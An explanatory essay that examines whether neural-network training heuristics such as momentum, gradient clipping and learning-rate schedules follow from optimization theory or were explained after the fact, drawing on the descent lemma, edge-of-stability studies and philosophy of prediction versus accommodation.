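# How to tell whether an optimizer heuristic was derived from theory or explained afterwards

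## Training heuristics, optimization theory and the question of origin

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit example data. People who train networks use many heuristics, which are rules of thumb they follow because the rules work. These heuristics cover how far to move the parameters at each step, how that distance should change over the run, and where in the network to put each kind of layer. Optimization theory is the mathematics of minimizing functions step by step, and it includes proofs of how fast a method converges.

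Many heuristics now have a theoretical account, but that account is not necessarily why the heuristic exists. A derivation is an argument from stated premises that selects the heuristic over its rivals. An after-the-fact explanation is an account that somebody built when practitioners already knew the heuristic worked. The same mathematics can be both, because the first label depends on whether the theory selects the rule and the second on which came first. For example, a theorist may find a conclusive argument for a heuristic ten years after it became standard practice. A theorem can also predate a heuristic but fit so many alternatives that it gives no reason to choose that one.

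### The vocabulary of training

The loss f(w) measures how badly a network with parameters w fits the data. Usually it is an average over n training examples,

f(w) = (1/n) · [f₁(w) + … + fₙ(w)],

where fᵢ is the error on example i. The gradient ∇f(w) collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

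wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ).

The factor α is the learning rate, or step size. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the method in 1847 and suggested either keeping α small or searching along the chosen direction for the lowest point. Choosing α is still a problem. Schmidt remarks in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026), a tutorial for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that the learning rate is often the most sensitive setting in the procedure.

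Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one random example or, more commonly, on a small random batch called a minibatch. With a billion examples, a one-example step takes a billionth as much computation as a full one. The minibatch gradient is correct on average but noisy on any particular step. Early in training, the true gradient is usually much larger than the noise, and SGD behaves like plain gradient descent. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks toward zero while the noise may not, and the parameters start to jitter. Optimization researchers call these the gradient-dominated and noise-dominated phases.

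A schedule changes the learning rate during training, for example by lowering it along half a cosine wave. Momentum adds a fraction β (commonly 0.9) of the previous step to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger and back-and-forth movements partly cancel.

How far a step can safely go depends on the loss's curvature as well as its slope. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Where the sharpness is high, the loss resembles a narrow valley, and a long step lands high on the opposite wall.

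### The descent lemma

Much of the theory of the learning rate grows out of a single inequality. A function f is L-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than L per unit of distance: ‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v. For a twice-differentiable loss this means that the curvature nowhere exceeds L. The descent lemma then bounds the loss at any point v, using only the loss and gradient at w:

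f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

The first two terms on the right extrapolate in a straight line, and the third is the most that curvature can add. Now put in one step of gradient descent, v = w − α∇f(w):

f(v) ≤ f(w) − α‖∇f(w)‖² + (L/2)α²‖∇f(w)‖² = f(w) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w)‖².

When α is between 0 and 2/L, the factor α(1 − αL/2) is positive, so the loss must fall unless the gradient is already zero. The factor is largest at α = 1/L, where its derivative, 1 − αL, is zero. The guaranteed decrease is then ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

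For example, if f(w) = Lw²/2, each gradient descent step multiplies w by 1 − αL. With α = 1/L, the first step lands on the minimum. With α = 1.9/L, the multiplier is −0.9, so w overshoots the minimum on every step but still converges. With α = 2/L, w alternates between the same two points, and with α = 2.1/L, the oscillations grow.

A learning rate of 1/L gives the best guarantee for a single step when only L is known, but Schmidt says it works terribly in practice. One reason is that L is a worst case over the whole loss landscape. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Schmidt calculates that steps can be about 25 times larger once the model assigns more than 99% probability to the right answers. Another reason is that the gradient may not point in the direction of sharpest curvature. A step that makes little immediate progress can also help later ones. On a quadratic loss with curvatures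 between μ and L, the best constant learning rate over many steps is 2/(L + μ), which is just under the 2/L limit on practical problems. For neural networks, no finite L holds across the whole landscape, so the lemma in this form cannot justify any constant learning rate.

Wu (2026) similarly complains in a set of research slides that classical theory prescribes small steps for stability, while the best step size in practice is large and the loss oscillates. Theorists have started to explain why large steps work. Wu and coauthors proved that they accelerate gradient descent on logistic regression.

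With noise added, though, the same algebra yields something that practitioners will recognize. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient across single examples and B the number of examples in a minibatch. The bound then guarantees that the loss falls on average if

α < (2/L) · 1 / (1 + σ²/(B‖∇f(w)‖²)).

When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the right-hand side is nearly proportional to B, so doubling the minibatch size lets you double the learning rate, up to the limit of 2/L. Practitioners call this the linear scaling rule. Schmidt says people arrived at it empirically, although it "comes from math". The algebra gives the proportionality, but nobody training a network knows L or σ², so practitioners still have to find the initial learning rate by trial.

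### Three test cases and a practical question

Three heuristics make useful test cases because each concerns a choice that people regularly face when training large networks. Learning-rate warmup raises the learning rate from a small value over the first part of training, instead of starting it at its full value. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD introduced by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, adapts the step for each parameter separately and has default values for its internal constants. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network. Designers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, must decide whether to place these layers before or after each block's main computation.

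The answers matter for a proposal to build AI systems that know numerical mathematics but not machine learning. Suppose developers manage to remove everything about training neural networks from such a system and leave its statistics, numerical analysis and optimization intact. Deleting every mention of warmup has little effect if the remaining mathematics singles out warmup, because the system can work the rule out again. But if people found warmup through trial runs and theory merely permits it, the system would have to redo at least some of the experiments to recover the rule.

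### Two cultures of optimization

Optimization researchers disagree about how much their theory has contributed. Mark Schmidt of the University of British Columbia addressed the dispute in one of the three invited tutorials at ICML 2026. He starts from two cultures that the late Dimitri Bertsekas, a pioneer of numerical optimization, described in 2016. In the theoretical culture, people treat convergence analysis as a branch of mathematics and value general statements and elegant proofs. People in the practical culture rely on experiments and ask, "if an algorithm looks promising on intuitive grounds, why bother with a convergence analysis?"

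Schmidt has belonged to both cultures, and in 2015 he thought they were merging, because some SGD methods with clean theory were also getting the best results. Then Adam took over, working far better on neural networks, and Schmidt says the gap between the cultures has since become enormous. His explanation is that theorists had concentrated on models with fixed features, such as logistic regression, whereas a deep network learns its features as it trains.

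His evidence is a pair of lists. One holds impressive theoretical results that have had little effect on practice, among them versions of SGD that need no learning rate from the user. The other holds methods that changed practice while the proof was missing:

- Adam, which began as a course project at the University of Toronto;
- the cosine schedule;
- AdamW, a repair to the way Adam handles weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step);
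- Muon, a 2024 optimizer that came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The lists are less clear-cut than they look, because Schmidt also notes that Muon is related to earlier work on spectral descent. For AdamW, however, he has something close to a documented sequence in which the method came first, then the confirmation, then the theory. Reviewers rejected the paper three times. According to the final assessment, earlier versions had lacked theoretical justification, but many groups had confirmed the improvement and "other researchers have offered possible explanations".

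Trial and error still looks inefficient. Schmidt cites a 2020 benchmark in which newer optimizers did not consistently beat Adam. In the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms, only one entry beat the AdamW baseline, and it was a version of AdamW that handles step sizes differently.

The researchers whom Schmidt quotes hold a wide range of views. Ben Recht is "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". Marta Skreta worries about datasets, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training) before the optimizer. Jason Lee would rather people understood existing algorithms than proposed new ones. James Martens finds theory "still a bit relevant, but not overly so", and considers the distinction between gradient-dominated and noise-dominated training its most important product. Tasos Kyrillidis thinks almost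 every modern trick fits naturally on the spectrum between the two, and Martin Jaggi is pleasantly surprised that classic optimization questions are central again.

These six remarks were hand-picked, so they can't stand in for a survey. They also contradict each other less than they seem to. Kyrillidis can be right that the tricks fit on the axis even if Recht is right that none of them came from it.

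Schmidt thinks a few simple ideas, mostly variations on the descent lemma, explain a lot of current practice and might let practitioners "skip some generations of grad-student descent" (slang for having students try out settings by hand). For a system without machine-learning knowledge, what matters is this second claim, that theory can save people trial and error. It is hard to check, because Schmidt chose his ideas already knowing which tricks had worked. But he also holds theory to a tougher standard, writing that theorists should have predicted that networks would need normalization before practitioners found out, and that they failed to do so.

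### The case for a coming theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept this account of the past but are much more hopeful about the future. They write that practitioners still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little role in their daily work. Even so, the fourteen authors argue that a predictive theory, which they propose to call learning mechanics, is on its way. They point to five bodies of work: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of individual hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. Their underlying reason for optimism is that training is fully observable. Anyone can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity,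 which careful experiments can reduce.

They want a theory that accurately predicts what typically happens, and care less about worst-case guarantees like the descent lemma. For example, when someone trains a typical network by gradient descent on the full dataset with learning rate α, the sharpness rises and then hovers near 2/α. The descent lemma uses the same limit to bound the learning rate for a given curvature, but here the curvature adjusts to the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and coauthors reported this pattern from experiments in 2021. A general quantitative explanation of why the sharpness stays near 2/α followed in 2022, but why it rises in realistic networks is still an open question.

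The paper's best example of a heuristic designed from theory is the maximal update parameterization (μP), a recipe for carrying settings from small networks to large ones. It writes the learning rate as α₀ · widthᶜ. The exponent c comes from analyzing infinitely wide networks and requiring that their internal features keep changing during training without blowing up. Practitioners still find α₀ by trial on a small model, then reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the infinite-width analysis doesn't fully explain how well the transfer works at the widths people use.

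They claim much less about optimizers. They say it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some work better than others, including why Adam and Muon beat SGD on large language models, and they expect the new theory to settle such questions within about a decade. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory of deep learning by arguing that the successes worth explaining are recent, that the field now attracts many more people, and that major sciences usually took decades too.

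*Quick paper review*, an assessment on the Alignment Forum, doubts that the present work is as useful as its proponents say. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, the reviewer points out that deep learning theory also had plenty of sophisticated machinery in 2016, and that all of it turned out to be even more wrong than today's. This is a fair warning against treating mathematical sophistication as a sign of progress, but it doesn't refute μP or the sharpness results. Even if the optimists are right, learning mechanics will rest on experiments with neural networks and on the structure of natural data, so a rule derived from it need not follow from numerical mathematics alone.

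## Checking what the theorem selects and whether its premises hold

A heuristic usually combines several decisions, and theory may support one of them but not the others. Suppose the advice is to lower the learning rate along half a cosine wave, start from a peak of 0.001, and raise that peak for larger minibatches. Gradient noise near a minimum is a good reason to lower the learning rate, but it is no reason to prefer a cosine to a straight line or a staircase, or to set the peak at 0.001.

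The first check is therefore to split the heuristic into four parts and judge each one separately:

- the direction, meaning whether to raise or lower a quantity;
- the functional form, such as a cosine, a straight line or a cut-off;
- the scaling, meaning how the setting should change with the batch size, the width of the network (units per layer) or its depth (number of layers);
- the constants, such as 0.001.

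Each part then gets one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | The premises pick this choice over its rivals | Doubling the learning rate when the minibatch doubles and noise dominates |
| Selected once measured | The premises give a formula, and somebody has to measure a quantity in it | The learning rate 2/(L + μ) on a quadratic loss |
| Permitted | The theorem covers this choice and also many that nobody uses | One particular learning rate below 2/L, if the theorem only guarantees that the loss falls |
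| Does not apply | A premise is false in a way that affects the conclusion | The learning rate 1/L on a network for which no finite L exists |

The linear scaling rule shows why it helps to grade the parts of a heuristic separately. The theory can at best select the initial learning rate once L and σ² are measured, because the rate depends on both. But if you compare two minibatch sizes while noise dominates, these unknowns cancel, so the theory selects the ratio of the two learning rates.

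The "permitted" grade causes the most trouble, because a theorem that only permits a value looks like support for it. A proof that a method converges for every learning rate below some limit covers the popular value and also covers one a million times smaller. Such a proof may reassure people who already use the popular value, but it could not have led them to choose it.

### Momentum on a quadratic

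Momentum is a good first case because the algebra is short enough to do in full. In the heavy-ball version, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, each step adds a fraction β of the previous one:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ) + β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁).

Take a quadratic loss with curvatures between μ and L and its minimum at zero. Along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λw, so the rule becomes

wₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − αλ)wₖ − βwₖ₋₁.

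Solutions behave like powers rᵏ, where r² − (1 + β − αλ)r + β = 0. The two roots multiply to β. When they are complex, each has size √β, and the error shrinks by a factor of about √β per step regardless of λ. This happens when αλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². A small β gives faster convergence inside this window but also makes the window narrower, so the best β is the smallest one for which the window still covers every curvature from μ to L. At that point αμ sits at the lower end and αL at the upper end. Dividing one by the other and solving for β gives

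β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))², where κ = L/μ.

The ratio κ is called the condition number. With curvatures between 1 and 100, κ is 100 and the best β is ((10 − 1)/(10 + 1))², or about 0.67. Each step then multiplies the error by about 0.82, compared with about 0.98 for the best constant learning rate without momentum. To cut the error a thousandfold, the heavy-ball method needs about 35 steps and plain gradient descent about 345.

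The formula makes the customary β of 0.9 optimal for a condition number near 1,440, but nobody chose 0.9 by measuring such a condition number. With β = 0.9 and a suitable α, the error shrinks by a factor of about 0.95 per step for every condition number up to 1,440. The example with κ = 100 then takes roughly 130 steps, which is almost four times the optimum but still far fewer than without momentum. So 0.9 works reasonably well over a wide range of condition numbers, but so do 0.85 and 0.95.

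On quadratics, the theory selects the use of momentum and the form of the update. It selects β only once somebody has measured κ; until then, 0.9 is just one of the values it allows. The formula for β generally doesn't apply to neural networks, because their Hessians generally have negative eigenvalues. The smallest curvature μ is then negative, so there is no meaningful κ to put in the formula.

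### What happened when researchers measured the assumptions

A grade based on algebra is only as reliable as the premises, many of which can be measured for neural networks. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) observe that most convergence proofs have the same structure. The theorist picks a measure of success, such as the average gap between the loss and its minimum, bounds it by an algebraic expression, and proves that the algorithm keeps that expression small. Tran and colleagues measured this expression during real training runs. This is more informative than testing an assumption such as convexity directly, because the inequality that the proof needs can hold even when the assumption is false.

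They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, and two language models of over 100 million parameters, BERT and GPT-2. Each ran with both SGD with momentum and AdamW. For proofs based on smoothness, they tracked a quantity they call the update correlation:

∇f(wₖ₊₁)ᵀ(wₖ₊₁ − wₖ).

They computed the gradient on the next minibatch, because the current one has already influenced the step and would bias the result. A negative value means the loss still slopes downhill in the direction the parameters just moved, while a positive value means it now slopes uphill, so the step has overshot the lowest point along its line. On simple convex problems, the average was negative, as expected from the usual proofs. In nearly all the deep-learning runs it was positive, even though training was going well. The exception was GPT-2 on a text collection called the Pile, but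 the value became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another collection.

Tran and colleagues conclude that analyses built on the descent lemma are "problematic in practice", but their measurement supports a slightly weaker claim. A positive update correlation counts against proofs that keep the learning rate at or below 1/L, but it doesn't by itself show that training has gone past 2/L. For example, on the quadratic Lw²/2 with a learning rate of 1.9/L, each step multiplies w by −0.9. The update correlation is (−0.9Lw)(−1.9w) = 1.71Lw², which is positive, yet the loss falls by 19% on every step, as the descent lemma guarantees.

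Two further measurements are harder to reconcile with the standard theory. In the ImageNet runs, the full gradient grew during training, although most proofs for nonconvex losses define success as reaching a small gradient. The measured smoothness L, meaning how fast the gradient changes between successive steps, rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate α, although the standard proofs treat L as fixed.

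They also tried changing the algorithm to fit a theorem. If you multiply each step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average change in the loss exactly equals a version of the update correlation, with no smoothness assumption. On GPT-2, the running totals of the two quantities matched closely. So at least one result from nonconvex theory held on a language model, but only for an optimizer with a random factor that practitioners don't normally use.

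### The edge of stability

An earlier example of curvature responding to the learning rate is the edge of stability, the tendency of the sharpness to hover near 2/α. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the exact gradient of the full dataset, so minibatch noise can't explain the effect. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.01, which puts the stability limit 2/α at 200.

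The sharpness climbed until it crossed 200. The parameters then began to swing along the direction of sharpest curvature, each swing larger than the last. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing until the run diverged. In the network, the loss spiked after about 215 steps and then resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and in a small transformer. With heavy-ball momentum, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/α, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

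In these runs the sharpness sat slightly above 2/α, where the descent lemma gives no guarantee. A learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/α throughout would make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image network, with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so a stable learning rate would have to be under 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at α = 0.16.

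They also tested the classical advice more directly, by measuring the sharpness during training and always setting the learning rate to one divided by the current sharpness, as the theory recommends. This did much worse than keeping the learning rate constant at one divided by the initial sharpness, even though the constant rate often made the loss go up.

Under minibatch SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can compute from the settings, although larger learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower.

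### From the puzzle to central flows

Why don't the swings blow up? The answer comes from keeping one more term in the Taylor expansion than optimization theorists normally do. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the direction of sharpest curvature, x the current displacement along u, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

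The middle term pushes the parameters back across the valley and changes sign with x. The last term contains x², so it keeps its sign from step to step. It makes each gradient step also move the parameters toward lower sharpness, and this push gets stronger as the swings grow. Once the sharpness drops below 2/α, the swings die down, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turn this mechanism into numerical predictions. The exact zigzag is often chaotic when several directions oscillate together, so they average it out and describe the smoothed path with a differential equation, the central flow. With a single oscillating direction it is

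dw/dt = −α[∇f(w) + ½σ²(t)∇S(w)].

Here σ²(t) is the average squared size of the swings. To find it, they require that the sharpness stay exactly at 2/α. Setting the rate of change of S to zero leaves one solution:

σ²(t) = −2∇S(w)ᵀ∇f(w)/‖∇S(w)‖².

They then compared the flow with real full-batch training on several architectures. It stayed close to the actual path through parameter space and predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The loss along the flow never increases, so it is a steady measure of progress even while the raw loss oscillates.

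This is a big improvement on having no explanation, but the derivation takes the plateau at 2/α from experiments and predicts the long-run path from it. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and the fit gets worse at very large learning rates. The flow also doesn't show which learning rate to use. A larger α moves the parameters faster but also confines them to flatter regions, where they may have to take a different route.

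Rigorous results exist for simpler problems. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves the same way and proves why its final sharpness ends up just below 2/α. Theorists are still proposing general frameworks, such as *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

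### Gradient clipping and a premise that came from measurements

Another response to failed assumptions is to measure how the loss behaves and build a new assumption from the data. The best-known case concerns gradient clipping, a heuristic that shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold before the optimizer takes a step. Clipping was already standard practice for language models when *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) analyzed it.

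They trained an LSTM, an older type of network for text, and estimated the local curvature as training went on. It varied greatly, and it was larger where the gradient was larger. They therefore replaced the constant L with a limit that grows with the gradient:

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖.

A loss that satisfies this inequality is called (L₀, L₁)-smooth. Ordinary smoothness is the special case L₁ = 0. The new condition covers many more functions, including every polynomial in one variable, while ordinary smoothness excludes cubics.

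A rough argument shows how clipping follows. If a safe learning rate is about one divided by the local curvature, it should be about 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖). Where the gradient is small, that is close to 1/L₀, a constant. Where the gradient is large, it is close to 1/(L₁‖∇f(w)‖), so the step length stays at about 1/L₁ however large the gradient gets, as it does with clipping. The two approximations are equal where the gradient norm is L₀/L₁, and *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) states a convergence result with a learning rate of 1/L₀ and a clipping threshold of L₀/L₁.

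For example, let L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 0.5, which gives a learning rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. If training starts where the gradient norm is 100, the curvature there can be as high as 52, so an unclipped run needs a learning rate of about 1/52 to be safe. Keeping that rate makes its steps 26 times too short after the gradient has shrunk.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can be arbitrarily slower than clipped gradient descent. Let M be the largest gradient norm at any point where the loss is no higher than at the start. The number of steps that fixed-rate gradient descent needs on the worst-case loss grows almost in proportion to M. Their bound for clipped gradient descent doesn't contain M.

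Given the premise, the theory behind clipping selects the direction, which is to shrink the learning rate when the gradient is large. It selects the form only loosely. Zhang and colleagues show that a smooth alternative, dividing the learning rate by the gradient norm plus a constant, always stays within a factor of two of the hard cut-off, so the same guarantee covers both. The theory selects clipping's constants once L₀ and L₁ are measured, but these still need measuring. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) describes recent research as a search for a threshold based on theory, and *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-smooth Problems* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates L₀ and L₁ during the run.

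The premise has held up fairly well in later measurements, at least in a version with separate constants for each layer. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) reports strong agreement with the measured smoothness in GPT-2 pretraining, and consistent results for an image network on CIFAR-10. Shulgin's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), finds that the layer-wise version tracks the training of a small GPT better than a constant does. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a line with two adjustable numbers per layer fits at least as well as a flat one. But the curvature also differs a lot between layers, which a single constant can't capture.

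These findings don't contradict Tran and colleagues' negative results. The curvature can closely follow L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖ even when the learning rate used in practice is too large for the theorem. Cohen and colleagues raised this objection in 2021. In Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent, the loss falls at every step, which doesn't happen at the edge of stability, so the premise about the loss and the condition on the learning rate need to be checked separately.

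### A proved schedule that few people use for networks

The silver step sizes have the opposite problem. For convex losses, theorists can compute sequences of learning rates that provably beat any constant rate. Jason Altschuler's silver schedule and Benjamin Grimmer's related long-step schedules mix moderate steps with an occasional very long one. Schmidt's example repeats a seven-step cycle: 1.5/L, 2.2/L, 1.5/L, 12/L, 1.5/L, 2.2/L, 1.5/L. The longest step is six times the 2/L limit. That step may well increase the loss, but the proof covers the cycle as a whole.

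By the standards of this section, that theory is excellent, because L determines every learning rate in the cycle and their order. Almost no other training rule has constants this well justified. Schmidt nevertheless says these schedules don't work great in practice. Like the 1/L learning rate, they ignore how sharp the loss is at the current point and in the direction of the gradient. Neural network losses aren't convex and have no finite L, so the grade is "does not apply".

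Schmidt also sees a similarity between silver schedules and the original cosine schedules. This gives the cosine only weak theoretical support, because the proof that silver schedules work well doesn't cover neural networks.

He sorts theories of the learning rate into four levels, from a single worst-case constant to the sequence of rates that gives the lowest loss at the end of the run. He says most theory is on the first level and practice is on the fourth.

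### When a false premise does no harm

If every false premise disqualified a theory, no heuristic could count as derived, because all applied mathematics idealizes. Engineers treat beams as perfectly elastic, for example, and their bridges stay up. The useful question is whether the theory's recommendation survives when you replace the false premise with a true one.

Sometimes the premise is stronger than the proof needs. Textbooks usually assume smoothness over the whole landscape, but Cohen and colleagues point out in the central-flows paper that the analyses generally need it only near the path that training takes. The lack of a global L therefore matters less than the fact that the sharpness exceeds 2/α on the path itself.

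In other cases, a failed premise weakens the conclusion by a known amount. For a convex loss, the sum of ∇f(wₖ)ᵀ(wₖ − w*) over the run is at least as large as the sum of f(wₖ) − f(w*), where w* minimizes f. Tran and colleagues measured the ratio of the first sum to the second, using the final weights of an earlier run as w*. If the ratio falls below 1 but stays above some positive number K, the usual proof still works and its bound grows by a factor of 1/K.

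On CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum, the ratio stayed above 0.5, so the bound at most doubles. For BERT it stayed above 0.1, which makes the bound up to ten times looser. Multiplying a bound by a constant doesn't change which learning rate minimizes it, so the recommended learning rate stays the same. For GPT-2 the ratio was negative, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity. When the ratio is negative, no positive K exists and the argument fails. Whether the false premise invalidates the argument therefore depends on the network, and finding out requires measuring the ratio.

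Idealizing the algorithm can be as risky as idealizing the loss. Shulgin examines several cases in which the method people run differs slightly from the one theorists analyze, and concludes that the differences are rarely harmless. One case is independent subnetwork training, in which each computer trains only part of the model to save memory and communication. He shows that computing gradients on these partial models can make the procedure settle away from the minimum of the original loss, and that an error remains however long it runs.

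Theory can support one part of a heuristic more firmly than another. Zhang and colleagues note that their linear relation between curvature and gradient size doesn't have to hold exactly. Clipping still beats a fixed learning rate as long as the two rise together. The threshold L₀/L₁ is less robust because it comes from the line's intercept and slope.

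## Establishing which came first and what the theorist already knew

Knowing whether the heuristic or the theory came first helps us judge how much the heuristic's success should raise our confidence in the theory, and whether someone who had never heard of the heuristic would have reached it from that theory. The order doesn't affect whether a theorem selects the heuristic.

### Prediction and accommodation

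Philosophers of science call a result a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if somebody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether predictions are stronger evidence back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory can't predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill answered in 1843 that such successes impress the "ignorant vulgar" and should carry no special weight with scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained that Whewell's view is tempting because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason provides the extra support, so a pure guess gains nothing from being made before the data were seen.

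Later philosophers distinguished two senses in which a result can be new. A result is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory, and use-novel if the theorist didn't build the theory to fit it. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before general relativity, so it wasn't temporally novel. But Elie Zahar argued that it was use-novel, because Einstein hadn't used it to construct the theory. Use-novelty is the more practical standard for training heuristics, because practitioners have usually adopted a heuristic long before a theorist looks at it. A theory built to explain clipping can still gain support from what it implies about another heuristic, even an old one.

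Patrick Maher's coin-flip example shows why order seems to matter. One person watches 99 flips, recites the sequence, and adds that flip 100 will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 outcomes in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same sequence, yet most people would trust only the second person about flip 100. Reciting flips you have already seen is no evidence that you can predict the next one, whereas a lucky guesser gets 99 flips right only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even if you assumed beforehand that only one person in a trillion can reliably predict coin flips, the second person is almost certainly one of them.

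Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem about equally credible on flip 100, because anyone can see the pattern. In his view, what matters is whether the parts of the theory cohere, and prediction is one way to find that out when you can't see it directly.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober attribute the danger of accommodation to overfitting. Measurements contain noise, so a good theory shouldn't match them perfectly. A theorist who has all the data can keep adding adjustable constants until the theory fits the noise too, which makes its predictions of new data worse. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of the data and predicts the rest, whereas Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building hers.

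If you can inspect both theories, you can check for overfitting directly, and then it no longer matters who saw the data first. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory assigns to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable constants. A theory with two constants and a log-probability of −50 scores −52, so it beats a theory with six constants and a log-probability of −48, which scores −54.

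This also answers an objection from Jarrett Leplin, who argued that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions" don't affect how well supported the theory is. The same equations could come from somebody who had memorized every result or from somebody who had seen none. Most defenders of prediction now accept this and hold the weaker position that the order of events is evidence of how freely the theorist could adjust the theory. Roger White calls this weak version uncontroversial.

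John Worrall's test is whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory, regardless of whether they used it. Often the theorist needs the result only to set a free constant, a number that the theory leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits, but those bands then give little support to the wave theory itself. If the theory, with that wavelength, correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, it gains real support.

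The momentum formula matches the customary β of 0.9 to a condition number near 1,440, but it would have matched 0.8 to about 320 and 0.99 to about 158,000. Because the formula can fit any β between 0 and 1, its agreement with 0.9 is no evidence that it describes neural networks. A proper test would be to measure the condition number first and then use it to predict the best β.

Accommodation isn't always suspect, though. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The hypothesis about the average is built to fit the data, yet it is as certain as a hypothesis can be. Fitting a constant is also good practice when there are independent reasons to trust the formula that contains it. Finnur Dellsén even argues that accommodation has an advantage, because researchers are less likely to have manipulated data that existed before the theory.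 In optimizer research, a theorist who runs experiments to confirm a new prediction can tune the baseline badly. A result that several groups obtained before the theory existed is safer from that bias.

### Confirmation and recoverability

All these philosophers ask about confirmation, meaning whether the evidence makes a theory more likely to be true. For an AI system that has lost its machine-learning knowledge, the question is whether a heuristic is recoverable, which it is if the system could rediscover it from the mathematics it retains, by proof, experiment or both.

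A theory can be true without giving anyone a way to derive a heuristic from it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors from 8,051 alone requires a search. Similarly, a proof that a heuristic works can be easy to check but hard to find.

A useful heuristic can also come from a doubtful theory. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers train. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation of why the method works.

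Leplin's objection is therefore much weaker against recoverability than against confirmation, because recoverability is a claim about what somebody can find given what they already know. Even if Mill and Keynes are completely right that order doesn't affect the truth of a theory, it still matters for recoverability whether the theorist had seen the answer.

Use-novelty is also too lenient here, because a theorist may fit no constants to a heuristic and still set out to explain it. Michael Gardner distinguishes use-novelty from problem-novelty, which requires that the result wasn't part of the problem the theorist was working on. He also points out that a theorist who knows a result may tailor the theory to it without noticing. The clearest evidence of recoverability therefore comes from a theorist who had never encountered the heuristic.

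Knowing the answer makes a derivation look easier than it was. Suppose an argument for a heuristic requires five choices, such as which quantity to bound and which term to drop, and each has four reasonable options. That makes 1,024 possible arguments. A theorist who already knows the heuristic can abandon an argument as soon as it stops leading there, and the published proof contains only the argument that worked. Someone who doesn't know the heuristic has to work through many of these arguments to the end, and then needs a way to tell which result is worth using.

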